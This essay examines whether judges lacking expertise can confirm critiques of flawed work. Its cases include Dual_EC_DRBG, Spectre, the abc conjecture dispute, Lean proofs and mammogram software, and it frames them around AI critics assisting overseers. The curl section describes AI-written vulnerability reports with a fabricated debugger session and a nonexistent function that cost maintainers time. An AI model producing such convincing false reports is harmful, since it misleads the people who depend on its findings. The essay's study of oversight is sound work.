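The people responsible for the standard were less able to judge it than outsiders could have known. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces notes that John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, wrote in a draft of a related standard. Kelsey wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "one of the NSA guys". But the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had supplied the design. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where $Q$ came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public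 key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked a different way of generating $Q$ and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly.

Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he had not seen why this was significant. Johnson's email was only a hint, but it pointed to the exact place, and Kelsey designed cryptographic standards for a living. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack to another standards body in 2005, and the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". At that stage the only assurance about the key came from the NSA, which was itself under suspicion.

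In September 2013, evidence from outside the mathematics changed matters. Newspapers reported on secret documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, and the *New York Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Bernstein and colleagues describe how, by then, dozens of commercial software libraries included the generator, and it was the default in one sold by RSA Security. NIST removed it from its draft guidance in 2014, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version without it, citing public concerns about the generator's security.

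This is only a partial counterexample. In 2007 it was easy to confirm that a key would break the generator, and as Schneier said, that was reason enough to stop using it. NIST was wrong to wait for evidence on a question that outsiders couldn't answer. But that question also mattered, because a fragile design is much less serious than a spy agency being able to read the traffic. Wentworth's point about unnoticed counterexamples looks sound here, because without a leak, people might still be calling the suspicion unproven.

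### Carrying out the attack

When an attack can be carried out, demonstrating it may help a judge even more than Christiano suggested. Spectre is a family of processor flaws that researchers made public in January 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will go next and starts on the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but it can leave traces in its fast memory, which other code can detect by timing how long data takes to read. A program can therefore leak a secret even if none of its written steps reveals it. A judge who read the code carefully and knew C well, but didn't know this about processors, would have good reasons to reject a true report. By running a demonstration, the same judge could see the secret appear on the screen.

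The judge should choose the secret that the attack must reveal. If the judge types in a random phrase, tells nobody, and the attack prints it, trickery is hard to imagine, and the judge has grounds to uphold the report without understanding the explanation. A false report would fail this test. Similarly, a judge could ask anyone who claims to have the Dual_EC_DRBG key to predict the generator's next number.

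A failed demonstration is less informative than a successful one. Some bugs appear only when two events happen in a particular order, or only on certain machines. One commenter on Wentworth's post could not write tests that reproduced some bugs, even when they knew exactly what the problem was. So a judge who rejects every report that lacks a working attack will reject some true ones.

A successful demonstration also leaves open how serious the flaw is. An attack that works on a researcher's own machine may require access that no real attacker would have. Conversely, a judge who sees a single harmless word leak may not realise that the same method would expose every password on a shared server. Judging severity requires knowing how people use the system, who can reach it and what it protects, which the demonstration does not show.

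It can also be hard to confirm that a repair works. In 2013 the network equipment maker Juniper said that its ScreenOS firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG safely because they passed its output through a second generator. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an analysis of the firewalls' software, found that this was false. The second generator's code never ran, though on a quick reading it seemed to. It sat in a loop that was meant to count up to 32, but another part of the program had already set the counter to 32. The firewalls therefore sent out the raw output of Dual_EC_DRBG. The researchers bought a firewall, installed their own $Q$ and decrypted a private connection passing through it.

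Here a demonstration exposed a protection that didn't work. If the attack had failed, that would not have shown the protection was sound, because another attack might have succeeded, just as `commonpath` stops only one of the two attacks on the "/safedir" function. A judge who relies on demonstrations needs a new one for every way around the repair, and somebody has to think of those ways first.

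Some harms also can't be observed by the judge. In December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS. An intruder had replaced Juniper's $Q$ with another one, presumably to decrypt connections. The firewalls kept working normally, and someone who only recorded the traffic and decrypted it elsewhere would have left no trace on them. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the software had been open to this kind of attack since 2008, and the researchers also did not know whether anyone had the key to Juniper's original $Q$. Other attacks are too dangerous to try, such as one on the safety controls of a running power station. If the critic supplies a simulation instead, the judge has to find out whether it is accurate.

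### AI-written reports to the curl project

Many judges never run the attack and see only the critic's record of it. Curl is a free program for transferring data, and its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. The project paid $500 to $10,000 for reports of real vulnerabilities. Then people began asking AI models to find vulnerabilities and submitting whatever the models wrote.

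*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a case that Stenberg described at a conference in February 2026. In May 2025, the curl project received a report of a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included attack code, instructions for setting up a test and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The debugger session was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl. Stenberg said he had wasted "far too much time" on it.

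This false critique could have been disproved quickly, since a search of the code for the function's name would have found nothing. But Stenberg had no particular reason to start there, because everything about the report looked right. The report easily met Christiano's standard of a plausible attack, and Stenberg was judging it as the person who had started curl and still led its development. A judge who knew less about curl would probably have done worse.

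Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Almost every report described its flaw as critical, the category with the highest reward. A maintainer of another project, which had never paid for reports, told him that such reports had increased by 600% there.

Stenberg tried making people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, though they could open new accounts. ITPro reported that seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours shortly before the project ended its payments in January 2026. Some of the recent reports described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and Stenberg said that dealing with them "took a good while". The maintainers could confirm the faults but still had to reject the claim that the bugs endangered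 anyone.

Christiano's claim was about correct reports, and curl's experience with those is much better. Brockmeier writes that Stenberg had used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that compilers, automated tests and security audits had missed. Some of these are easy to check once they are pointed out. A tool may flag a comment that doesn't match the code beneath it, or code that contradicts the specification, and a maintainer can compare the two. Stenberg still wanted a clever person to decide whether each finding was real, valid and important, and he said the patches the tools suggested were never good.

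Stenberg blamed the flood of bad reports on people more than on AI. A person who understood the code could use the same kind of tool and discard its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Most of the people hoping for a reward could not tell a real vulnerability from an invented one, so they left all the checking to the maintainers.

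## What a judge must already know to recognise an error that is shown

Psychologists were studying whether people recognise a right answer they did not find themselves long before anyone proposed AI critics. In a typical experiment, people work on a problem alone and then in a group, so that researchers can see whether a member who has the answer can persuade the rest. The members who are wrong are roughly in the position of a judge who hears a critique, except that the flawed answer is their own.

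Laughlin and Ellis (1986) named the property that matters here *demonstrability*, which is the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show it to be right to people who did not find it. They gave four conditions for it:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic.
2. The problem contains enough information to settle the answer within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
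4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) quotes the original wording of the third condition, which requires "sufficient knowledge of the system to recognize and accept a correct solution". This condition is about the judge, so a critic can help meet it only by teaching the judge something. A better critic helps mainly with the fourth condition.

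### One correct member or two

If all four conditions hold, one correct member should be enough to bring the group round. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". Under "truth supported wins", the correct member prevails only if at least one other member also has the right answer. Suppose each person has a chance $p$ of solving the problem alone and each group has $n$ members. Truth wins predicts that the share of groups with the right answer will be

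$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

and truth supported wins predicts

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $n=4$, the predictions are 59% and 18%, so it is fairly easy to tell which rule a set of groups follows.

Groups that work on mathematical problems usually come close to "truth wins". On vocabulary, general knowledge and verbal analogies, they more often follow "truth supported wins". This is probably because anyone who can add can check a sum on the spot, while a person who happens to know a rare word has nothing to show the others. Without a dictionary, the best evidence they can get is a second member who says the same thing. The symlink complaint about "/safedir" is similar. A judge with no manual would want to hear from another programmer, and would then be accepting the complaint on the word of two people instead of one.

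Errors can be easier to demonstrate than truths. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) had people work out a hidden rule from examples, either in groups of four or as four separate individuals. The groups matched the second-best individual at recognising the correct rule, but matched the best individual at rejecting rules that didn't fit. This is what one would expect if seeing a counterexample helps people reject a wrong rule, since any member can point one out to the rest of the group.

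### Groups on the selection task

The best-known success for groups is on the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In one version, four cards show A, B, 7 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule.

Many people pick A and 7, but the right answer is A and 4. A vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 7 could, because the rule allows any letter behind an odd number. This explanation is short and relies only on the meaning of "if".

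Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9% of students solved a problem of this kind alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. Truth wins predicts at most 43%, which is the chance that a group of six includes someone who can solve the problem alone. Many of the groups must therefore have worked out the answer together, with no member knowing it at the start. This suggests that discussion helps, but the result combines finding the answer with recognising it, and a judge who is shown an error only needs to recognise it.

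### A printed argument against a wrong answer

Trouche and colleagues separated the effect of an argument from the effect of the confidence of the person making it. In one experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The students then read another participant's argument on paper, which didn't show how confident that person had been.

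A larger online experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because the puzzle leaves out whether Linda is married.

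| Puzzle | Wrong at first, read a sound argument: changed to the right answer | Right at first, read an unsound argument: changed to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two similar (counting occasions) | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Linda, one chosen argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Linda, arguments drawn at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

Nearly all of those who changed their minds about Linda could properly justify the new answer (62 of 65, and 38 of 41), so they had confirmed the argument and not just deferred to it. People who rated their reasons for the wrong answer highly were, if anything, more likely to change it.

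Another part of the result is less encouraging for the critic plan, because more than half the people who read a short, sound argument kept their wrong answer, even though the puzzle contained every fact they needed and no technical terms. The zeros in the last column don't show that weak judges reject bad arguments either, because everyone in that column had already solved the puzzle.

A control experiment comes closer to testing weak judges. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which can't be determined, and then showed people the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had chosen the right answer, which was now also the tempting one, changed it. So people were responding to the argument's logic and not to how it sounded. But the false critique was crude, since it was about married people looking at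 unmarried ones, and rejecting it let people keep the answer they found natural.

Face-to-face discussion worked better than printed critiques. In another experiment, students in Switzerland tried the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Of the 22 groups analysed, 11 included at least one person who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In four of those 11, the most confident member had a wrong answer. Group members can ask questions and get a new explanation when the first one doesn't work, which readers of a printed critique can't do.

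The students then had to solve two new problems alone. One had the same structure as the Linda puzzle. The other looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so a student who had merely learned to answer yes would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both problems, which suggests that they had understood the argument and not just agreed with it. The test is demanding, so the other 24 may have followed the argument but been unable to repeat it, or they may have gone along with the group.

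### When a correct member fails to persuade

Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. On the third, only 8 of 13 such groups did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He makes €20, but many people think he makes €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for looks like a €10 loss.

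The children who were right had added and subtracted correctly. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children could not explain why the other answer was wrong, so the more confident child often won. A proof of the right answer doesn't always show where the wrong one fails, and a judge who sees two convincing calculations needs to know that. Someone who has thought about the problem for longer might point out that if the collector had bought and sold two different stamps, nobody would see a loss.

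Confidence has mattered in other experiments too. Trouche and colleagues report that Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave easy mathematical problems to pairs. The pair adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong. However, some members who gave the right answer in such experiments may have guessed it from a list of options, in which case they would have had no argument to offer.

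Some judges fail to recognise an error because they lack a concept. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave 13-year-olds a problem that depends on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, or how fast something turns. A child at the edge of a roundabout travels faster than one near the middle, but both have the same angular speed. Groups did worse than individuals. Trouche and colleagues argue that the wrong answer may have had better arguments behind it, given what the children knew. A judge without the relevant concept can weigh the arguments sensibly and still reject a correct critique.

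### Weak performers and better answers

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill often also lack what they need to judge it. If they are right, the judges who most need a critic's help are also the least able to assess it.

The paper is best known for its findings on self-assessment. On a 20-question logic test, the weakest quarter of students scored in the 12th percentile on average but believed they had scored in the 62nd. Critics have shown that much of this pattern can arise even if weak performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. In Fortune (2023), a researcher describes giving 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings. The weakest quarter beat 12.5% of the others on average but rated themselves at the 50th percentile, because the ratings were random. The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022)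 calls the effect autocorrelation, because the test score is also part of the gap between score and self-rating, so the two are bound to be related. Scientific American cites the raw scores, where the weakest quarter got about 10 questions right, the strongest quarter got about 17, and both groups guessed about 14.

These are good objections to the famous graph, but they are much weaker against two other parts of the paper. Those parts matter more here because they concern how well people judge answers rather than how they rank themselves.

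In one study, Kruger and Dunning invited back the weakest and strongest quarters from a grammar test and had each person mark five other students' tests. The 17 weak students were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the 19 strong ones by about 1.8. The groups were small, and this difference was only just statistically significant. After seeing that others did worse, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the weak students did not lower theirs after seeing better answers than their own. Nobody had told the weak students which answers were wrong, or why, so the experiment shows what a judge can do without a critic.

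The other part is closer to a critique. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten selection tasks. The weakest quarter got 0.3 of the ten right on average and thought they had got 5.5. A random half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a packet that explained how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Among the weakest quarter, those with the packet judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly on average, and those without it judged 3.5 correctly. Because the packet was assigned at random, the objections about random data don't apply to this difference.

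The weakest students clearly learned from the packet that their old method was faulty, which is encouraging after ten minutes of explanation. It is less clear whether they learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one, because nearly all the answers they marked were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored about 9.7.

Kruger and Dunning also limit their claim to fields where knowing the subject and doing it well are nearly the same thing, such as grammar and logic. A basketball coach, by contrast, may judge a shot expertly without being able to make it. Leike's example of spectators at a match resembles the coach's case, but reviewing a proof or a security patch is much more like judging grammar.

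### Goldman's novice and two experts

A judge who can't follow an argument may still have grounds for believing it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has to decide which to believe. He divides the experts' statements into *exoteric* ones, which the novice may be able to check, and *esoteric* ones, which only people with expertise can check. Some esoteric statements use words the novice doesn't know, but the novice can understand others and still have no way to tell whether they are true.

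A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can see that the car now starts after a mechanic's repair. An attack that reveals a judge's own secret phrase also turns an esoteric claim about software into something anybody can observe.

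Goldman separates two ways in which an argument can justify belief. In *direct* justification, the hearer has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In *indirect* justification, the hearer infers from how the experts argue that one of them knows more. Only direct justification counts as confirming a critique. Seeing the eclipse or the repaired car also counts, although it confirms only that the prediction was right and leaves the expert's explanation unchecked. Indirect evidence gives a judge reasons to trust the critic:

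- **Performance in debate.** One expert may answer every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of expertise, but warns that a quick and smooth reply may only show practice at debating. It is weaker still with language models, which reply quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right.
- **Agreement and credentials.** Other experts may take one side, or may have certified one of the two as competent.
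- **Interests.** Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of those that nonprofit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
- **Track record.** A novice can check earlier claims that have since become exoteric. Goldman considers this perhaps the best source, because curing an illness or landing a spacecraft on the moon is very hard to do by luck.

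Agreement is easy to overrate. Suppose expert $X$ believes a claim $H$, and then the novice learns that $Y$ believes it too. By Bayes' rule, $Y$'s agreement multiplies the odds that $H$ is true by

$$\frac{P(Y\text{ believes }H\mid X\text{ believes }H,\ H\text{ true})}{P(Y\text{ believes }H\mid X\text{ believes }H,\ H\text{ false})}.$$

If $Y$ is a disciple who repeats whatever $X$ believes, both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if $Y$ follows $X$ 80% of the time, whether $X$ is right or wrong. $Y$'s agreement adds evidence only if $Y$ is more likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong. If two critics share a model and its blind spots, the second critic's agreement may therefore add very little. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle does not hold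 in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for novices to try to settle a disputed issue themselves, because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. That seems right for a whole dispute. People who use critics hope that pointing out a flaw will narrow the dispute to one step that the novice can settle.

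### Four things a judge may lack

Whether the novice can do this depends on what they lack. The experiments and Goldman's distinctions suggest four things a novice might lack, and a few minutes of explanation help much more with some than with others.

A judge must understand the words used to point out the error. A judge who has never heard the word "symlink" can learn it from one sentence, because the definition uses ideas the judge already has, such as "folder". "Angular speed" takes longer for a child, who needs a new concept as well as a new word. The number of words in a definition that need their own definitions is a rough guide to how long a term takes to learn. If there are one or two, the judge can learn it in minutes, but if each definition leads to five more, the judge needs something closer to a course.

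**The judge may need a background fact.** The "/safedir" judge needed to know that `abspath` doesn't resolve symbolic links. A critic can state this in seconds, but the judge must then trust the critic about the fact instead of the critique. To confirm the critique, the judge needs a source the critic doesn't control, such as a manual, a measurement or a quick test. If one exists and the critic says exactly where to look, this gap, too, takes only minutes to close. A general rule, like the one for the selection task, is even easier to check because the judge can try it on examples.

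A judge may need a trained eye to recognise an error. A radiologist may see a tumour in a shadow that looks like ordinary tissue to others. The critic can circle the shadow and name the features that matter, and the judge can agree that a shadow is there but still be unable to tell it from harmless ones. People learn to do this from many examples with known answers, which usually takes months or years. A judge who seems to have learned it from an explanation should have to sort some fresh cases, both faulty and sound, with nothing circled. A judge who fails this test can wait for an outcome that anyone can observe, or rely on the critic's track record.

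**The judge must be able to hold the whole argument in mind.** The Linda puzzle has only two cases, and many people still did not accept the solution when they read it. A judge may know every word and fact in a refutation with forty cases, and agree with every line, yet lose track of whether the lines cover every possibility. More explanation can make this worse by adding to what the judge has to remember. Paper, diagrams and a better order all help, but only if the argument can be divided into parts that the judge can check separately. When it can't, the judge needs long practice with the subject to recognise twenty separate pieces as one familiar pattern, as a chess master does.

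## Located errors that outsiders could not confirm

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw, which Kempe admitted he could not repair.

The problem arises when an uncoloured country has five neighbours that use all four colours. Suppose the neighbours are, in order around it, red, blue, yellow, blue and green. To free up blue, Kempe swapped blue and green throughout the connected patch of blue and green countries containing the first blue neighbour, and swapped blue and red throughout the connected patch of blue and red countries containing the second. In the one case that simpler swaps do not solve, a chain of red and yellow countries stops the first swap from reaching the green neighbour, and a chain of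 green and yellow countries stops the second from reaching the red one. Kempe concluded that both blue neighbours would change colour, making blue available.

Each swap is harmless alone. But the first can turn green countries in the second chain blue, which breaks the barrier that the second swap relies on. In 1890 Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which this happens. A judge with coloured pencils can carry out the swaps and see them fail, without knowing how Heawood found the map or whether four colours really are enough. (They are, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976.)

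Kempe had also described his swaps so clearly that nobody could say Heawood had tested some other method. Since 2018, a dispute over a much longer proof has depended on whether its critics tested the method the proof actually uses.

### The gap at Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture is about sums $a+b=c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares $c$ with the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For 5 + 16 = 21 this product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, much more than 21, but for 5 + 27 = 32 it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that just seven of the 3,044 such sums with $a$ and $b$ up to 100 have a product smaller than $c$. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, $c$ is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many sums.

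In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They run to more than 500 pages and rely on about 500 pages of his earlier work. He called the theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Several number theorists read as far as Corollary 3.12 in the third paper and could not follow its proof. In March 2018 two of them, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, later that year, and Stix is an expert in Mochizuki's own field. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they concluded that there is no proof.

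Their complaint comes down to a factor in one inequality. Let $Q$ be the quantity that Mochizuki needs to bound, and $D$ the quantity that is supposed to bound it. His argument takes an average over terms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in each term it multiplies $Q$ by the square of the term's number. With three terms, and leaving out small corrections, the inequality is

$$-Q\ \le\ 2D-\frac{1+4+9}{3}\,Q,$$

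which gives $Q\le\frac{6}{11}D$, a real limit on $Q$. Scholze and Stix argue that Mochizuki's reasoning supports the inequality only without the squares:

$$-Q\ \le\ 2D-Q.$$

Now $Q$ cancels. What remains is $0\le 2D$, which is true but puts no limit on $Q$ at all.

They think the squares must be removed because the two sides of the inequality come from different copies of the number line, and the argument links several such copies in a ring. To keep the squares, Mochizuki has to stretch one copy relative to another. Converting a number from copy to copy all the way round the ring then multiplies it by a square, as if someone had changed dollars into euros, then yen, then dollars again, and ended up with nine times as much money. If the scales agree all the way round, the squares disappear.

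Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm that the squares matter. But to confirm the critique, a judge also has to know whether this ring of copies accurately represents Mochizuki's proof, and the two sides disagree completely about that. Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had treated objects as identical that his theory must keep apart. Scholze and Stix admitted to "radical simplifications" but said that Mochizuki had accepted some of them in Kyoto and had not convinced them that the others were wrong. They also said they were certain the problem would remain if all the details were restored.

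That last assurance is the weak point of the critique. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, complains that nobody has precisely stated, let alone proved, how the simplified theory relates to his own. He isn't neutral, but an outsider can't check how certain the two critics are.

The most careful outside examination so far supports part of each side's case. Project LANA (2026) is an international group of somewhat more than ten mathematicians. Its core members include Hoshi, who was at the Kyoto meeting, and Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had studied the papers in depth. The group agrees with Scholze and Stix that the ring does not fit together, and that forcing it to fit would make the inequality useless. Mochizuki had made the same point. But in the group's reading, his proof never uses the ring. It calculates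 one volume in two ways, directly and through a long algorithm that leaves some choices open, and it requires the direct answer to be among the algorithm's possible outputs. LANA's members believe the abc conjecture would follow if this requirement were proved. They have no proof of it, but they do not think it is obviously false.

Critics of Corollary 3.12 argue that Mochizuki has not justified the step, and also that small changes can't rescue the strategy. LANA's work makes the first critique considerably easier to uphold, since a team that wanted to understand the step spent years on it and still could not write the argument out. LANA takes no position on the second. Many of its members think the original papers contain no proof that anyone could formalise, but they did not reach full agreement. In July 2026 ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*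 (2026) announced that the project was still suspending judgement, because the gap might be real or might reflect its members' own lack of understanding.

Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He argues that one of Mochizuki's central definitions is inadequate, and that Scholze and Stix noticed the problem but drew a false conclusion from it. So even after the flaw was pointed out, a judge has to weigh three expert accounts of what it is rather than answer one easy question.

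### Whom other mathematicians believed

No mathematician can check every result their work depends on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and journals they trust. This trust helped Mochizuki, who had a brilliant reputation, for the first five years. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote in 2017 that mathematicians were very reluctant to say there was a problem because they could not point to a definite error.

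After 2018, appeals to reputation mostly went against Mochizuki. Brian Conrad of Stanford called Scholze and Stix "extremely careful and thoughtful mathematicians" whose concerns deserved an answer. Mochizuki writes that when he asked other people for a precise version of the objection, he received no reply or "blind declarations of faith" in two top mathematicians. His own side makes similar appeals. He cites peer review, but he edited the journal that published the four papers in 2021. The blog post *Latest on abc* called it unheard of for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts still publicly maintained that it was flawed. Ivan Fesenko, a supporter, counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Conrad had written in a blog discussion in December 2017 that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for it.

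Goldman's point about agreement implies that a colleague who learned the theory from Mochizuki adds little evidence if he would have agreed whether or not the proof was correct. The readers who got stuck are better evidence, because at least some of them got stuck independently. Quanta Magazine reports that late in 2015 three mathematicians, including Scholze, wrote to Conrad without being asked, and that each had been able to follow the papers until the proof of Corollary 3.12. But a correct step with a terrible explanation would stop readers too, so their difficulty is good evidence that something is missing from the written proof and much weaker evidence that nobody could supply it.

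Most outsiders didn't know the theory well enough to compare the simplified version with the original. Scholze thought this would not matter much, since other number theorists could easily have followed the week's discussions. He may be right about the discussions, but even Minhyong Kim, then at Oxford and an expert by almost anyone's standards, said after the report came out that he would still have to check more carefully for himself before making up his mind.

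### What a proof assistant can settle

A proof assistant such as Lean might settle an argument about whether one step follows from another. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The four-colour theorem has had a formal proof for years. Someone writing a formal proof can't skip a step just because it seems obvious, and the judge doesn't have to follow the steps.

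The length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle to checking it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model has formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, gives its length as about 17 million lines of Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have held that argument in mind, but checking it in Lean did not require anyone to. The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified that the code proves the library's statement of the hypothesis.

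The judge still has some work to do. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three checks: that Lean accepts the proofs, that they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. Software can do most of the first two. There is also a small risk that Lean itself accepts an invalid proof, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug of this kind. The third check needs a person who understands the mathematics, and Szeider carried it out for OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

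Mochizuki gives a good example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a community believes that Pythagoras' theorem is $x^2\cdot y^2=z^2$. Somebody could prove in Lean that this formula is false for right triangles, and the community would announce that a computer had refuted Pythagoras. The proof would be correct, but it would have nothing to do with the real theorem, $x^2+y^2=z^2$.

This makes Lean much better at confirming Mochizuki's proof than at confirming the critique. If someone formalised IUT all the way to the abc conjecture, a judge would only need to check the final statement, which is short and uses familiar ideas. Odd definitions in the middle couldn't make the conclusion false. But if someone formalised the disputed step and proved that it fails, Mochizuki could reply that the definitions were not his, and the judge would be back to comparing two versions of a very difficult theory.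 An unfinished formal proof is even weaker evidence, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which shows exactly where the gap is but not whether anyone can fill it.

Formalising has at least made the dispute more precise. Mochizuki's argument relies on certain objects being "linked". LANA's members point out that if this only means that an isomorphism (a structure-preserving match) exists between them, it is true of any two objects of that kind and adds nothing. Formalising the argument in Lean would require a more specific definition, whereas someone reading the papers can pass over such a word for years.

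*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, describes Lean code for the last part of the disputed step. Mochizuki says the code successfully records the logic but is still skeletal and not ready for the public. LANA's members, who had seen code from his side, thought it contained many black boxes and had not overcome the difficulty.

The abc conjecture may be settled another way. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working heavily with Claude, had proved abc and several other famous conjectures. He first released only the formal statements, with "sorry" in place of every proof. Mathematicians can already check whether the statements express the conjectures correctly, and Lean can check the proofs once they are out. Even a correct proof of abc would not show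 whether Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it, because a true theorem can be given a bad proof, as Kempe did for the four colour theorem.

### Correct marks on mammograms

Radiologists can dismiss a cancer that software has correctly pointed out to them, and lack of training can't explain this. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on medical images. In breast screening, the radiologist typically reads the mammogram alone, then looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically Missed Cancer*, tested radiologists on mammograms that included cancers missed at screening. The radiologists ignored 71% of the software's correct marks.

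These cancers were harder to see than most, since a trained reader had already missed them once. The mark also shows the reader a place but gives no reason, and locating a flaw takes both. A radiologist who looks there again and sees ordinary tissue learns only that the software classified it differently.

When the software marks a spot that the radiologist had dismissed, the mark is usually wrong. Suppose it makes two marks per woman and five women in 1,000 have cancer. Of the 2,000 marks, at most about ten can be on a cancer, even if the software marks every cancer in two views. A radiologist who dismissed every mark would be right at least 99.5% of the time. It's hard to stay alert to the exceptions then, and in practice the marks did not help much. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read with and without CAD. The radiologists detected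 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

Newer systems are much more accurate, and screening with them finds more cancers. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the rates of false alarms were nearly the same. But the AI's output also determined which mammograms needed two readers, so the trial doesn't show how well radiologists judged its marks.

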